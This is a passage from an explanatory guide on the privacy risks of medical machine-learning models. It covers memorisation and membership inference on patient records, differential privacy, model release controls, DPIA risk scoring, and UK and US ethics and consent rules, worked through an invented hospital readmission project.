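The full model appears to have retained weak traces of many patients but no confident recall of individuals. In the best version, 30,529 training patients had scores above 0.1, against 22,311 with scores below −0.1. Only one patient scored above 0.5, meaning that the model gave the right label a probability of more than 75%, and one scored below −0.5. Recovering a random letter does not show that anyone could recover a diagnosis, and the audit requires a separately trained model.

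The extra labels barely affected performance. The average AUC on five hospital prediction tasks was 0.815 with them and 0.817 without, and for 30-day readmission it was 0.703 either way. A hospital could therefore plan such a test before training. The invented readmission model cannot output a label, so its team would need to vary the test, for example by adding made-up patients with random outcomes and checking whether the model learned those outcomes.

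### Models trained on clinical notes

Free text can leak much more. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model with about 9 billion parameters on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of US family doctors. They left the names in and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then varied how much an attacker would know.

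When prompted only with facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses at about chance level. But when the prompt contained a patient's name, date of birth, doctor, practice and most recent visit date, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder, the generated note included at least one passage copied from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of cases. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. With this prompt, the AUC for revealing sensitive diagnoses was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Ronaghi and colleagues found that the AUCs were lower by 0.29 and 0.32 for matched patients outside the training data, so being in the training data made a large difference to patients' privacy.

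Measuring harm by the amount of copied text overstates it. In this setting, 36% of the tokens the model copied belonged to standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain", and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. A useful test report separates such text from passages that reveal something about one person.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, make a related distinction between memorisation that is beneficial (recalling a clinical guideline), uninformative (repeating a standard disclaimer) and harmful. They found harmful memorisation in models they had fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's health system to help with diagnosis. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information of the kinds HIPAA protects. The team also read 200 outputs and found other potentially sensitive details,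 such as family relationships, in 98 of them. Further training may not remove what a model has already memorised. In one comparison, up to 87% of the memorised content remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks.

Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, which gives a model repeated chances to learn it. Deleting exact duplicates only partly fixes this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that near-duplicates contributed up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies did. A copied and lightly edited note could therefore still add to the risk.

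Ronaghi and colleagues used notes that contained patients' names, which makes their experiment a severe case. Removing names before training would make it harder to target a particular patient with a prompt, although redaction software misses some names and the events in a note can also identify someone. The experiment's results support the readmission project's plan to leave out clinical letters at first.

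### How often a positive result is right

Even a test that rarely makes mistakes can produce many false alarms if most of the people tested were never in the training data. Suppose the hospital retrains its final model on all 400,000 patients, and a membership inference test flags 1% of them and 0.1% of non-members. The share of flags that are correct is:

0.01M ÷ (0.01M + 0.001N)

Here M is the number of members and N the number of non-members.

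| Non-members per member | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 400 | 4,000 of 4,400 (91%) |
| 9 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 of 7,600 (53%) |

The test is the same in both rows. Researchers often use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes methods easier to compare but may be far from what an attacker would face. If the attacker tested everyone in a country of 40 million people, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. But an attacker who already knew that someone lived near the hospital and had been seriously ill would start with much better odds. A DPIA should therefore state which population a test result applies to.

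The same caution applies to the abortion result in the clinical notes study. When the model disclosed an abortion in response to the appointment details, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had the diagnosis, compared with 7.8% in the full training data. If the model's error rates stayed the same, about 80% of its disclosures would be correct in the full data, which would still be a serious leak.

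### Why averages hide the patients most at risk

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the invented test gives the right answer for 403,600 of 800,000 people, or 50.45%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Average accuracy alone would make the test look useless, even though 91% of its flags are correct and it exposes 4,000 patients.

Knolle and colleagues found this problem in real medical data. They studied seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that each patient was in the training data for about half of the models. They then compared how confident the two sets of models were about each record. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a transformed scale) for models that trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are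 the same for models that did not, then:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. With no gap, the AUC is 0.5. If the gap is 2.33 times the denominator, the AUC is 0.99, and an attacker could tell almost every time whether a model had trained on that record. Each patient's score was the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

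The average results were close to chance, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients. Knolle told Physics World, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning" (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

The number at risk grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a small model. With three progressively larger models, the share rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Size may not fully explain the increase, because the largest model also worked with more detailed images than the one before it.

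Patients from small groups were often more exposed. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared among the most vulnerable 1% of records 126% more often than expected from their share of the data. Black patients appeared there 31% more often than expected, and cancer patients 18% more often. A likely reason is that the model has few similar records to learn from, so it is more prone to memorising the ones it has.

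Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using only one borrowed model for comparison, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, however, so part of that success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. The attacker also needs at least part of the target's record. For some emergency patients, age, sex, main complaint and vital signs were enough, and a relative or colleague might know these details.

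### When a model counts as anonymous

In 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it does not, and regulators must decide case by case. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

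- someone extracting that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- someone obtaining that person's data through queries, deliberately or by accident

The assessment applies the same "means reasonably likely to be used" test as for a dataset, and must allow for the model leaking or being reused in an unplanned way. A model that only hospital staff can reach may need less testing than one on a public website. The company in the readmission project would receive the model file itself, so testing the model only through queries would not be enough.

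Because the standard applies to every person, a good average result cannot establish anonymity. It is less clear whether successful membership inference against a few patients is enough to rule out anonymity. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that controllers may need to test for, which suggests that it matters. A hospital could reply that the attacker must already hold part of the patient's record and would learn only that the person had once been a patient there. That reply is reasonable for a general hospital but weak for an HIV clinic. Either way, the hospital would have to show why the attack is unrealistic, since the EDPB expects most models trained on personal data to need a thorough evaluation.

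The legal scholar Corrales Compagnucci points out in *Europe Tightens Data Protection Rules for AI Models* that the Opinion is not legally binding, though he expects EU regulators to follow it. The UK regulator does not have to follow it, but an English hospital that plans to sell its model in the EU should expect buyers to ask for this evidence.

### What the DPIA file should contain

A controller that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures taken to anonymise the model were effective, it may conclude that the controller has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. The EDPB ideally wants to see the DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary, along with the DPO's advice. It also looks for a record of the attacks the controller considered, the measures it took at each stage, and the information it gave to organisations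 that will use the model.

The test results need enough detail for someone else to judge them. The EDPB asks who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, and it warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that particular attack. The research above suggests some further checks for an assessor:

- *The version.* The team should test the file that the company will receive, since an earlier version may have memorised less.
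- *The attacker.* The report should state what the attacker knows about the patient, and whether they have the model file or can only send queries.
- *The controls.* There should be similar held-out patients, and a model known to memorise that the test successfully catches.
- *The people most at risk.* Results should cover individual patients and small groups as well as the average, and count all of a patient's records together.
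- *The method.* The name of a test is not enough. In the paper on synthetic records, Stibbe and colleagues compared four health-record generators whose developers all reported "membership inference". One method ignored the order of events, and another simply labelled the closest half of the records as members.

The EDPB also suggests recording the ratio of training data to parameters, because a model with many parameters and little data has more room to memorise. The full model in the canary study had nearly six training tokens per parameter (about 290 million tokens for 49.5 million parameters). The version that memorised its 1,000 patients had roughly one token for every 39 parameters, assuming their records were of average length. A high ratio is only supporting evidence, because a patient with a very unusual record may still stand out in a large dataset.

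For a small model such as the one in the readmission project, thorough testing is feasible. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, on seven datasets, would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If the hospital does not test, or if the results leave real doubt about whether the model reveals some patients' records, the DPIA should treat the model as personal data. The hospital would then need a legal basis for giving the model to the company, and the company would need one for using it.

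## Choosing safeguards and judging the risk that remains

The hospital has to protect both the coded histories that the university trains on and the finished model that the company wants. Most safeguards cover only one of them. Access rules for the records, for example, do not protect patient data that the model has memorised. For this reason, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, propose assessing a model's privacy risk in the setting where people will use it.

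### Coarser dates and fewer fields

Removing fields or making them less precise makes it harder to match a record to a known person, and gives the model fewer personal details to memorise. The readmission project needs exact timing for recent events, but an operation from eight years ago could be dated by quarter and year only. The team can measure how much this reduces the model's performance with the same comparison it uses to justify each field.

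Many histories would still be unique. Even if the records gave only the quarter and year of each delivery, someone who knew the children's birthdays could identify about two-thirds of the mothers with three deliveries. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, points out that k-anonymity and similar methods offer no formal guarantee against an attacker with outside information. The hospital should blur the details the model doesn't need, then rely on other measures to protect the histories that are still unique.

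### Secure data environments and output checking

In a secure data environment, the six university analysts work on the hospital's system and cannot download records. This keeps copies off laptops and lets the hospital log who opened which records. An analyst could still recognise a neighbour's history on the screen. The work is also slower, because staff have to check everything that leaves the system.

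Those checks developed around tables. The Department for Education's *Statistical disclosure control policy for DfE data*, which covers pupil data in a secure service run by the Office for National Statistics, sets a minimum count of 10. Researchers have to justify any smaller count and get the data owner's permission to release it. NHS England once capped each request in its environment at 1,000 rows or 30 columns but has since dropped the limit, according to its user guide, *Output your results*. Rules like these work because a checker can see the problem in the table itself, such as a count of three teenagers with HIV.

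A large model file contains no such cells, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters whether it contains patient records. Its size can't rule this out either. Suppose each of the 400,000 patients has 1,000 coded events, at two bytes per code. The whole dataset takes up 0.8 gigabytes. A model with two billion parameters, also at two bytes each, takes up four gigabytes, five times as much as the records it was trained on. This doesn't show that the model contains them, but a dishonest analyst could hide records in the parameters.

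A small model is easier to check. If the readmission model is a formula with 300 coefficients, one for each diagnosis or test, a checker can ask how many patients had each one and remove any coefficient that is based on fewer than ten patients. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee, which runs a secure environment, says in *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* that checking a model means judging a risk, whereas checking a table means looking for definite proof of individual data.

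### Guidance on releasing a model

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) distinguishes controls on the model, such as limiting how closely it can fit its training data, from controls on queries, which apply when the model stays inside a trusted research environment and users send it questions. It also advises these environments to withhold some records from researchers, so that staff can simulate attacks on the model using records they know were not used to train it.

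*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models by their type of output. For models that store training records, it gives the options of anonymising the training data first or letting trusted users query the model without holding it. For other groups of models, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

The most complete framework is RELEASE-AI, which Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues published in July 2026 in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*. It has 28 statements covering a project from design to release. Each specifies who is responsible, such as the researcher or the output checker, and whether they must, should or could do it. Projects are tiered by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, so a small formula need not go through the same process as a language model trained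 on clinical letters.

At Eastern England SDE (2026), a regional NHS secure data environment, researchers use a set of tools called SACRO-ML during development to spot settings that make memorisation more likely, and again after training to attack the finished model. Output checkers then release the model, send it back for changes or refuse it. Their decision depends heavily on what they count as a pass, so the procedure should require attack results for individual patients as well as averages.

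HIC also reserves the right to refuse to release a model, as it explains in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, and may reassess a project's approvals if the project's plans for AI change midway. The readmission team should therefore get the release conditions in writing before training the model. Otherwise the company could pay for a year's work and then find that HIC will not release it.

### Federated learning and synthetic data

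Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains on its own patients' data and sends parameter updates to a coordinator, who combines them. This avoids creating a single large file that someone could steal. But the updates can reveal patient data, and the combined model can memorise records, as any other model can. Encryption can hide each hospital's updates from the coordinator, but it does not change what the finished model retains.

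The readmission project has only one hospital's records, so federated learning would not help train the model. It could become useful if other hospitals later wanted to help improve the model. The hospitals would first have to agree on how to code diagnoses and dates, which may well take longer than training the model.

Synthetic data are artificial records from a model that has learned to imitate real ones. The university could usefully write and debug its code on them without seeing a patient's history. Training the final model on them is riskier. The generator can memorise the real records it learned from, and if its developers strictly limit this, the artificial records may lose the patterns that the final model needs. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, tested synthetic training data for models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge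 notes. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct codes a model finds with the share of its suggestions that are right. A model trained on real notes scored 0.52. Models trained on privacy-protected synthetic notes scored about 0.22, and loosening the protection barely raised the score.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let D be a dataset that includes a particular patient, and D′ the same dataset without that patient. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of models it might produce:

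Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, normally at most one divided by the number of patients, or 1 in 400,000 here.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let O be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the patient was in the training data. If the patient was in the data, the probability of getting such a model is the attacker's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. So:

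true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this to an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It leaves out δ, which is too small to matter here.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Members correctly flagged, out of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | at most about 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.74% | at most about 3,000 |
| 4 | 5.5% | at most about 22,000 |
| 6 | 40% | at most about 161,000 |
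| 8 | No useful cap (the formula gives 298%) | potentially almost all |

The limit applies to each patient individually, including those with very unusual records. It also holds against someone who has the model file and can query it without restriction, and against attacks not yet invented, which makes differential privacy particularly suitable for a model that will leave the hospital. It does not prevent someone from correctly guessing facts about a patient using general medical knowledge that the model would have learned without that patient's data.

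The usual training method is called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in the following way:

1. For each patient in a small batch, the computer works out how that patient's data would shift the parameters.
2. If the shift is larger than a fixed limit, the computer shrinks it to that limit, so that no patient can have an outsized effect.
3. It adds the shifts together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and takes the average.
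4. It updates the parameters with this noisy average and repeats the process with another batch.

Software tracks the total privacy budget used across these steps. Training several versions on the same records uses more of it, so a team that tries 50 settings and reports only the ε of the last one understates the total.

### Why the protected unit must be the patient

The definition depends on what counts as "one person's data". Standard software protects each training example. If every discharge is a separate example, then D and D′ differ by one discharge, and the budgets add up across a patient's discharges. A patient with 12 discharges at ε = 1 each is protected only at ε = 12. The sickest patients, who come back most often, would therefore have the least protection. With seven discharges, the cap at a false-positive rate of 0.1% already exceeds 100%, because e⁷ is more than 1,000, so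 it no longer limits anything.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared protecting each heart trace with protecting each patient's whole set of traces. They trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and tested whether training on a patient's earlier traces changed a model's predictions for that patient's later ones. With ε = 1 per trace, predictions still changed significantly for a substantial share of later traces. With whole-patient protection, at most two traces were affected in one dataset and none in the other, even at very loose privacy budgets.

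They protected whole patients crudely, by keeping only each patient's latest trace. The readmission model needs the history, so its team should instead combine all of a patient's examples before shrinking and adding noise. Duplicate records also weaken the guarantee, because if the hospital registered someone twice under different numbers, the software treats that person as two patients.

The same experiments found a harm that a DPIA concerned only with leaks would overlook. Models trained on a patient's earlier, healthy records were more likely to miss a new condition when that patient returned. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and Knolle and colleagues simulated the deployment rather than observing it in a clinic. But the readmission hospital plans to use its model in the same way, on patients whose records trained it.

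Changing the type of model may be the easiest protection. On emergency department records, the effect appeared in 2.25% of later visits with a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), compared with 0.12% with a neural network and 0.04% with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. Random forests are popular for this kind of data. The readmission team should try logistic regression first and move to a more complex model only if it predicts clearly better on the validation set.

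### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

DP-SGD alters the model's calculations at every training step, and the loss of accuracy can be large. A TUM (2026) press release quotes Georg Kaissis, one of the researchers on these studies, as saying that DP's modifications "do not affect the model's calculations", which is misleading for a hospital choosing a training method. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy loss on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table shows their averages alongside results from the other two sources.

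| Task and measure | Without DP | Stricter budget | Looser budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, model first trained on other chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.871 | 0.821 (ε ≤ 1) | 0.830 (ε ≤ 9) | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays, model first trained on everyday photographs (AUC) | 0.846 | 0.668 (ε ≤ 1) | 0.726 (ε ≤ 9) | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| Abdominal CT scans (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) | 0.993 (ε = 8) | Mohammadi and colleagues |
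| Tabular health data (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.70 (ε = 1) | 0.92 (ε = 10) | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Skin images (accuracy) | 69% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Diagnosis codes from discharge notes, best DP method (F1) | 0.52 | 0.26 (ε = 2) | 0.33 (ε = 6) | Dufour and Duncan |

Pretraining on chest X-rays makes a big difference because the model then has less to learn while differential privacy is adding noise to its training. But the pretraining X-rays also came from patients, so the developer either leaves them unprotected or applies differential privacy to the pretraining too. Pretraining with differential privacy gave an AUC of 0.772 at ε ≤ 1.

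The readmission project's data most resemble the tabular row, where the stricter budget lowered AUC by 28 points and the looser one by six. More generally, models tend to stay useful at budgets around 8 or 10, but at those values the formula gives no useful cap on membership inference. A hospital learns very little from a developer's claim of "differential privacy" unless the developer also gives ε, δ and the protected unit.

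A loose privacy budget can still be defended. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, found that even very large budgets could prevent attackers from reconstructing training images, with little loss of accuracy. In Dufour and Duncan's tests, membership inference did no better than guessing at any budget from 2 to 6. This second result is weaker than it looks because they reported only averages and used fairly simple attacks, which reached an AUC of just 0.57 against the unprotected model. A hospital that chooses ε = 8 should still test the finished model thoroughly, because it cannot rely on the mathematical guarantee alone.

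A single accuracy figure can also hide the fact that a model is useless. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) includes a test on detecting diabetic eye disease. Ordinary DP-SGD reduced the AUC from 0.713 to 0.614, but at the chosen threshold the model detected only 4% of the people with the disease, because it classified almost everyone as healthy. A model trained with a newer method, which adds noise to fewer parameters, detected 52% and had an AUC of 0.682.

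DP-SGD tends to reduce accuracy most for small patient groups. It shrinks unusually large shifts, which often come from unusual patients, and the noise it adds can hide a pattern that only a few hundred people share. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which DP-SGD widened accuracy gaps for under-represented groups. Dufour and Duncan found a similar effect for less common diagnoses using synthetic notes. At ε = 6, the F1 score for high blood pressure, the most common code, fell from 0.73 to 0.59. For acid reflux, which was less than a third as common in the training notes, it fell from 0.53 to 0.23. Most of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed did not check subgroups.

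These may be the same patients whom an unprotected model is most likely to expose. The hospital therefore has to compare missed readmissions in each group with and without DP, and decide whether the extra privacy is worth the worse predictions, rather than simply choose the smallest ε. Computing time matters much less, since direct DP training took Dufour and Duncan 5 to 10 hours instead of 3.

### Keeping the model inside the hospital or giving the company a copy

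If the model stays inside the hospital, an attacker needs an account on the hospital's systems. Most staff with an account can already open patients' records, so they would gain little by attacking the model. The hospital can also log queries, limit their number and show doctors "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact probability, which makes membership inference harder, though not impossible. If a new attack appears, the hospital can withdraw the model the same day.

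It cannot do that with a copy. Anyone with the file can test as many invented patients as they like without leaving a trace, examine the parameters, and wait for better methods of attack. A licence can forbid re-identification and resale and give the hospital grounds to sue, but it does not retrieve a stolen file. The company's customers may hold copies too.

Copies have one privacy advantage, because another hospital can run its copy on its own computers and keep its patients' data there. If the model stays at the first hospital and others use it through a query service, they must send it their patients' records for every prediction. This protects the 400,000 people in the training data but creates a new flow of data about the other hospitals' patients. The first hospital must also run a service that other hospitals depend on around the clock.

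Giving the company a copy of a logistic regression with 300 coefficients, each based on at least ten patients, is reasonable if the attack tests find no exposed individuals. Doing the same with a large generative model trained on named letters would be reckless, because Ronaghi and colleagues extracted patient information from one using the details in an appointment reminder. When researchers announced Foresight, the Science Media Centre published comments from Luc Rocher, who called building private generative models for health an unsolved problem and argued that they should stay under strict NHS control. Foresight's developers kept it in an NHS secure environment.

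In cases between these, the hospital should ask why the company needs the file. If the company only wants to know how well the model works elsewhere, partner hospitals could run the test and return the results.

### Scoring the risks before and after

In a DPIA, assessors normally rate each risk for likelihood and severity, then rate it again with the safeguards in place. Suppose the hospital rates both on scales from 1 to 4 and multiplies them, with 1 to 4 counted as green, 6 to 9 as amber and 12 or more as red. In the original plan, the university holds the coded records on its own servers and the company gets an untested random forest. The revised plan uses a secure environment and a tested logistic regression. The last column adds patient-level DP training at ε = 1. All the ratings are invented.

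| Risk to patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Revised plan with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the coded records recognises a patient and reads their whole history | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Someone with the company's copy works out that a person was a patient | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| The model misjudges a returning patient because it memorised their earlier records | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
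| The model misses more readmissions in a small patient group | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The grid shows which safeguard acts on which risk. Differential privacy does not protect the records in the secure environment and may make the last risk worse, so the hospital might reasonably leave it out. A psychiatric hospital, where being in the training data reveals more about a patient, would give the second risk a severity of 4 and might decide to use it.

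The arithmetic deserves much less trust. A severity of 4 is not measurably twice as bad as a severity of 2, so multiplying severity by likelihood gives a number with no real meaning. It also gives a remote chance of ruining someone's life the same score, 4, as a near-certain minor nuisance. That conflicts with the EDPB template. PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* reports that the template allows a controller to find a risk unacceptable because the harm would be very severe, even if it is unlikely. The first risk in the table is green after safeguards, but the controller still needs to discuss whether its severity makes it unacceptable.

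The grid also leaves unclear whether likelihood means the chance that something happens to a particular patient or to at least one patient. Suppose each patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being identified during the project, which is remote for any one person. Across 400,000 patients, the expected number identified is four, and if the cases are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one patient is identified. The same risk could score 1 or 4 for likelihood, depending on which meaning the assessor uses, and many forms have no question about this.

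Assessors also have an incentive to score risks below the red threshold. Lowering the likelihood in the first row from 3 to 2 would change the score from 12 to 8 and the rating from red to amber. The team could then avoid consulting the regulator without changing the project.

The hospital would describe each risk more honestly with a short written estimate than with a colour, because readers can dispute a specific estimate in a way they can't dispute "amber". For the first risk, it could write that six analysts will see the records for two years, and that some of them live locally and might recognise a patient by accident. It could add that it expects this to happen to between zero and five people, and that the harm could be very serious for anyone with a psychiatric admission. It should also give the evidence for that range and say what would change it.

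The EDPB template also lists factors that make a risk worse, which according to PPC Land include a very large number of people, sensitive data, people in a dependent position such as patients, and exposure to outside attackers. The first three apply to the readmission project from the start, and the fourth applies once the company receives its copy. For any extra safeguard, the template requires a new rating of the residual risk and a plan with a responsible team, a timetable and monitoring.

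### When the hospital must consult the regulator

Article 36, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* of the UK GDPR, requires controllers to consult the regulator when processing would carry a high risk if they did nothing to reduce it. Read literally, this could cover almost every DPIA, since most are done because the processing looked risky before any safeguards. The ICO applies the duty only where the residual risk is high.

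The hospital would send the ICO the DPIA, the purposes and methods, the safeguards, each organisation's role and its DPO's contact details. The ICO considers the whole submission and any risks the hospital failed to list, and pauses its response deadline while it waits for missing information. The hospital could appeal to a tribunal against a ban or a limit on the processing, but not against a warning.

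Very few controllers get this far. In answer to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) gave the number of DPIAs it had received under Article 36, for every kind of organisation in the UK:

| Year | DPIAs submitted |
|---|---|
| 2018/19 (from 25 May) | 4 |
| 2019/20 | 3 |
| 2020/21 | 10 |
| 2021/22 | 4 |
| 2022/23 | 6 |
| 2023/24 (to mid-October) | 3 |

That is 30 submissions in almost five and a half years. In another response, the ICO counted only four consultations in 2022/23 where the controller could not reduce a high risk, so some of the six submissions that year may not have met the test.

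Health organisations in England alone must write a DPIA for every AI technology they introduce, so it is hard to believe that honest scoring across the whole country produces about six unresolved high risks a year. The low numbers do not prove that controllers score their own risks too leniently, because a controller can often reduce a high risk, and one that cannot may drop the plan without telling anyone.

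The readmission project should not require consultation. If tests show that the company's copy would expose some patients, the hospital can retrain the model, choose a simpler one or keep the model in-house. Consultation would become necessary only if the hospital still wanted to release a model it knew to be high-risk, in which case it should also re-examine its reasons for releasing it.

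## Taking the project through ethics review alongside the impact assessment

The hospital now has a draft DPIA, with safeguards chosen and risks scored. Before it can extract any records, it also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and legal authority to use confidential records without patients' consent.

The project cannot easily avoid ethics review. The current *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* requires review if someone de-identifies confidential patient records specifically for the study. It exempts data that are anonymous to the researchers who receive them, but the coded histories don't qualify, because anyone who knows the birthdays of a woman's three children could identify her.

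### What a committee weighs that a DPIA may leave out

People writing a DPIA usually take the project's purpose as given and rarely ask whether the research question is worth answering. An ethics committee has to consider that, because it weighs benefits against risks. If a readmission score that hospitals already use works as well as the new model would, the study offers little benefit to weigh against the risk to 400,000 people. But the committee will not usually make that comparison itself, because UK policy leaves scientific review to the sponsor and the committee only looks for assurance that it has happened. The hospital should therefore find a peer reviewer who has built prediction models and ask for a comparison with existing scores.

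UK committees also check that a study does not exclude people without good reason, for example because of their age, ethnicity or disability. The readmission team's data rules can also exclude people. If the team drops everyone with less than a year of history, it will lose many recent migrants. The DPIA covers a related risk, that the finished model works worse for some groups, so one analysis of who is missing and who gets worse predictions can serve both reviews.

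Most DPIAs pay little attention to commercial benefit. An ethics committee can ask what the company expects to earn, what the hospital gets in return and whether patients know a company is involved. UK policy does not forbid profit, but it puts the dignity, rights, safety and well-being of the people in the research above everyone else's interests.

American boards have a narrower remit. Under the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research. A board could take this to exclude harm to patients at other hospitals that later buy the model. Under the same rules, a consent form may also need a statement about commercial profit if the research involves biospecimens such as blood or tissue, but there is no equivalent for records.

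### Waiving consent in the United States

In the United States, the ethics board can itself waive consent. Many studies of hospital records are exempt and need no waiver, but a university outside HIPAA that kept named records would probably need one. 45 CFR 46.116(f) sets five criteria for a waiver, and the board must document that the study meets all of them.

| Criterion | The readmission project |
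|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Arguable while the records stay in a secure environment; harder to show if the company gets an untested model |
| The team could not practicably do the research without the waiver | Probably met: many of the 400,000 patients will have moved, and those who replied would differ from those who did not |
| If the research uses identifiable information, the team could not practicably use it in a non-identifiable form | Met for the engineers who link each patient's records, but not for analysts, who do not need names |
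| The waiver will not adversely affect patients' rights and welfare | Depends on how the hospital treats earlier refusals and controls the release of the model |
| Patients will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate | Individual letters are unlikely; a public notice would be easy |

The first criterion, minimal risk, is the hardest to apply. It means that the likely harm is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. That comparison works for a blood test but is much less helpful for a leaked psychiatric history, because there is no agreed figure for how often such leaks happen in daily life. Uniqueness estimates and attack tests like those in the readmission project's DPIA would give an American board a better basis than intuition for judging the risk.

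The fifth criterion often has little effect on studies of old records. According to *Waiving Informed Consent*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, if it is impractical to ask large numbers of patients for consent, it will generally not be appropriate to contact them afterwards either. A patient may therefore never learn about the study. However, a board cannot waive consent for anyone who has already refused broad consent to future research on their information.

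Boards have also differed in how they apply waivers. According to a paper on the website of the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which discusses an older version of the rule, uncertainty could lead boards to wrongly withhold or grant waivers, especially in multi-site research. The current rules require most multi-site studies within the United States to rely on a single board, which prevents two boards from disagreeing about the same study. Different boards may still treat similar studies differently.

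### Section 251 and the national opt-out

An English ethics committee cannot set aside the duty of confidentiality. For research, the HRA makes that decision under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, on advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG). Relatively few projects take this route. In 2025, the CAG issued 130 final outcomes, including some for projects that were not research (Health Research Authority, *Confidentiality Advisory Group*, 2026), while UK ethics committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies.

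Health Research Authority's *5.1 Assessment of Information Governance, Data Protection Compliance and Data Security* (2025) sets out the law's broad definition of confidential patient information. It includes anything derived from a health record, even indirectly, if the person handling it could identify the patient from it, alone or with other information they are likely to obtain. The readmission project uses such information in at least two places. The two data engineers, who are unlikely to count as members of the care team, read named records to build the extract. The six university analysts then see coded histories that could identify some patients. The model file could also meet the definition if the company could identify a patient from it. The hospital's application should cover all three, or explain why one of them does not need support.

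The Health Research Authority's *Guidance for CAG applicants* (2026) requires a protocol, a diagram of the data flows and a written recommendation from the applicant's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality. Applicants should also show that they have discussed with patients or the public the use of records without consent, since general support for medical research is not enough. The hospital must tell patients about the project, for example through posters, letters or the local press, and CAG does not accept a GDPR privacy notice as a substitute.

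The National Data Opt-Out lets patients in England make a standing choice to keep their confidential information out of research and planning. CAG expects applicants to apply it and to offer a separate opt-out from the particular project. The engineers should remove the records of anyone who has opted out either way before they replace identifiers with codes. Removing someone later means using the key to find their records, and perhaps retraining the model.

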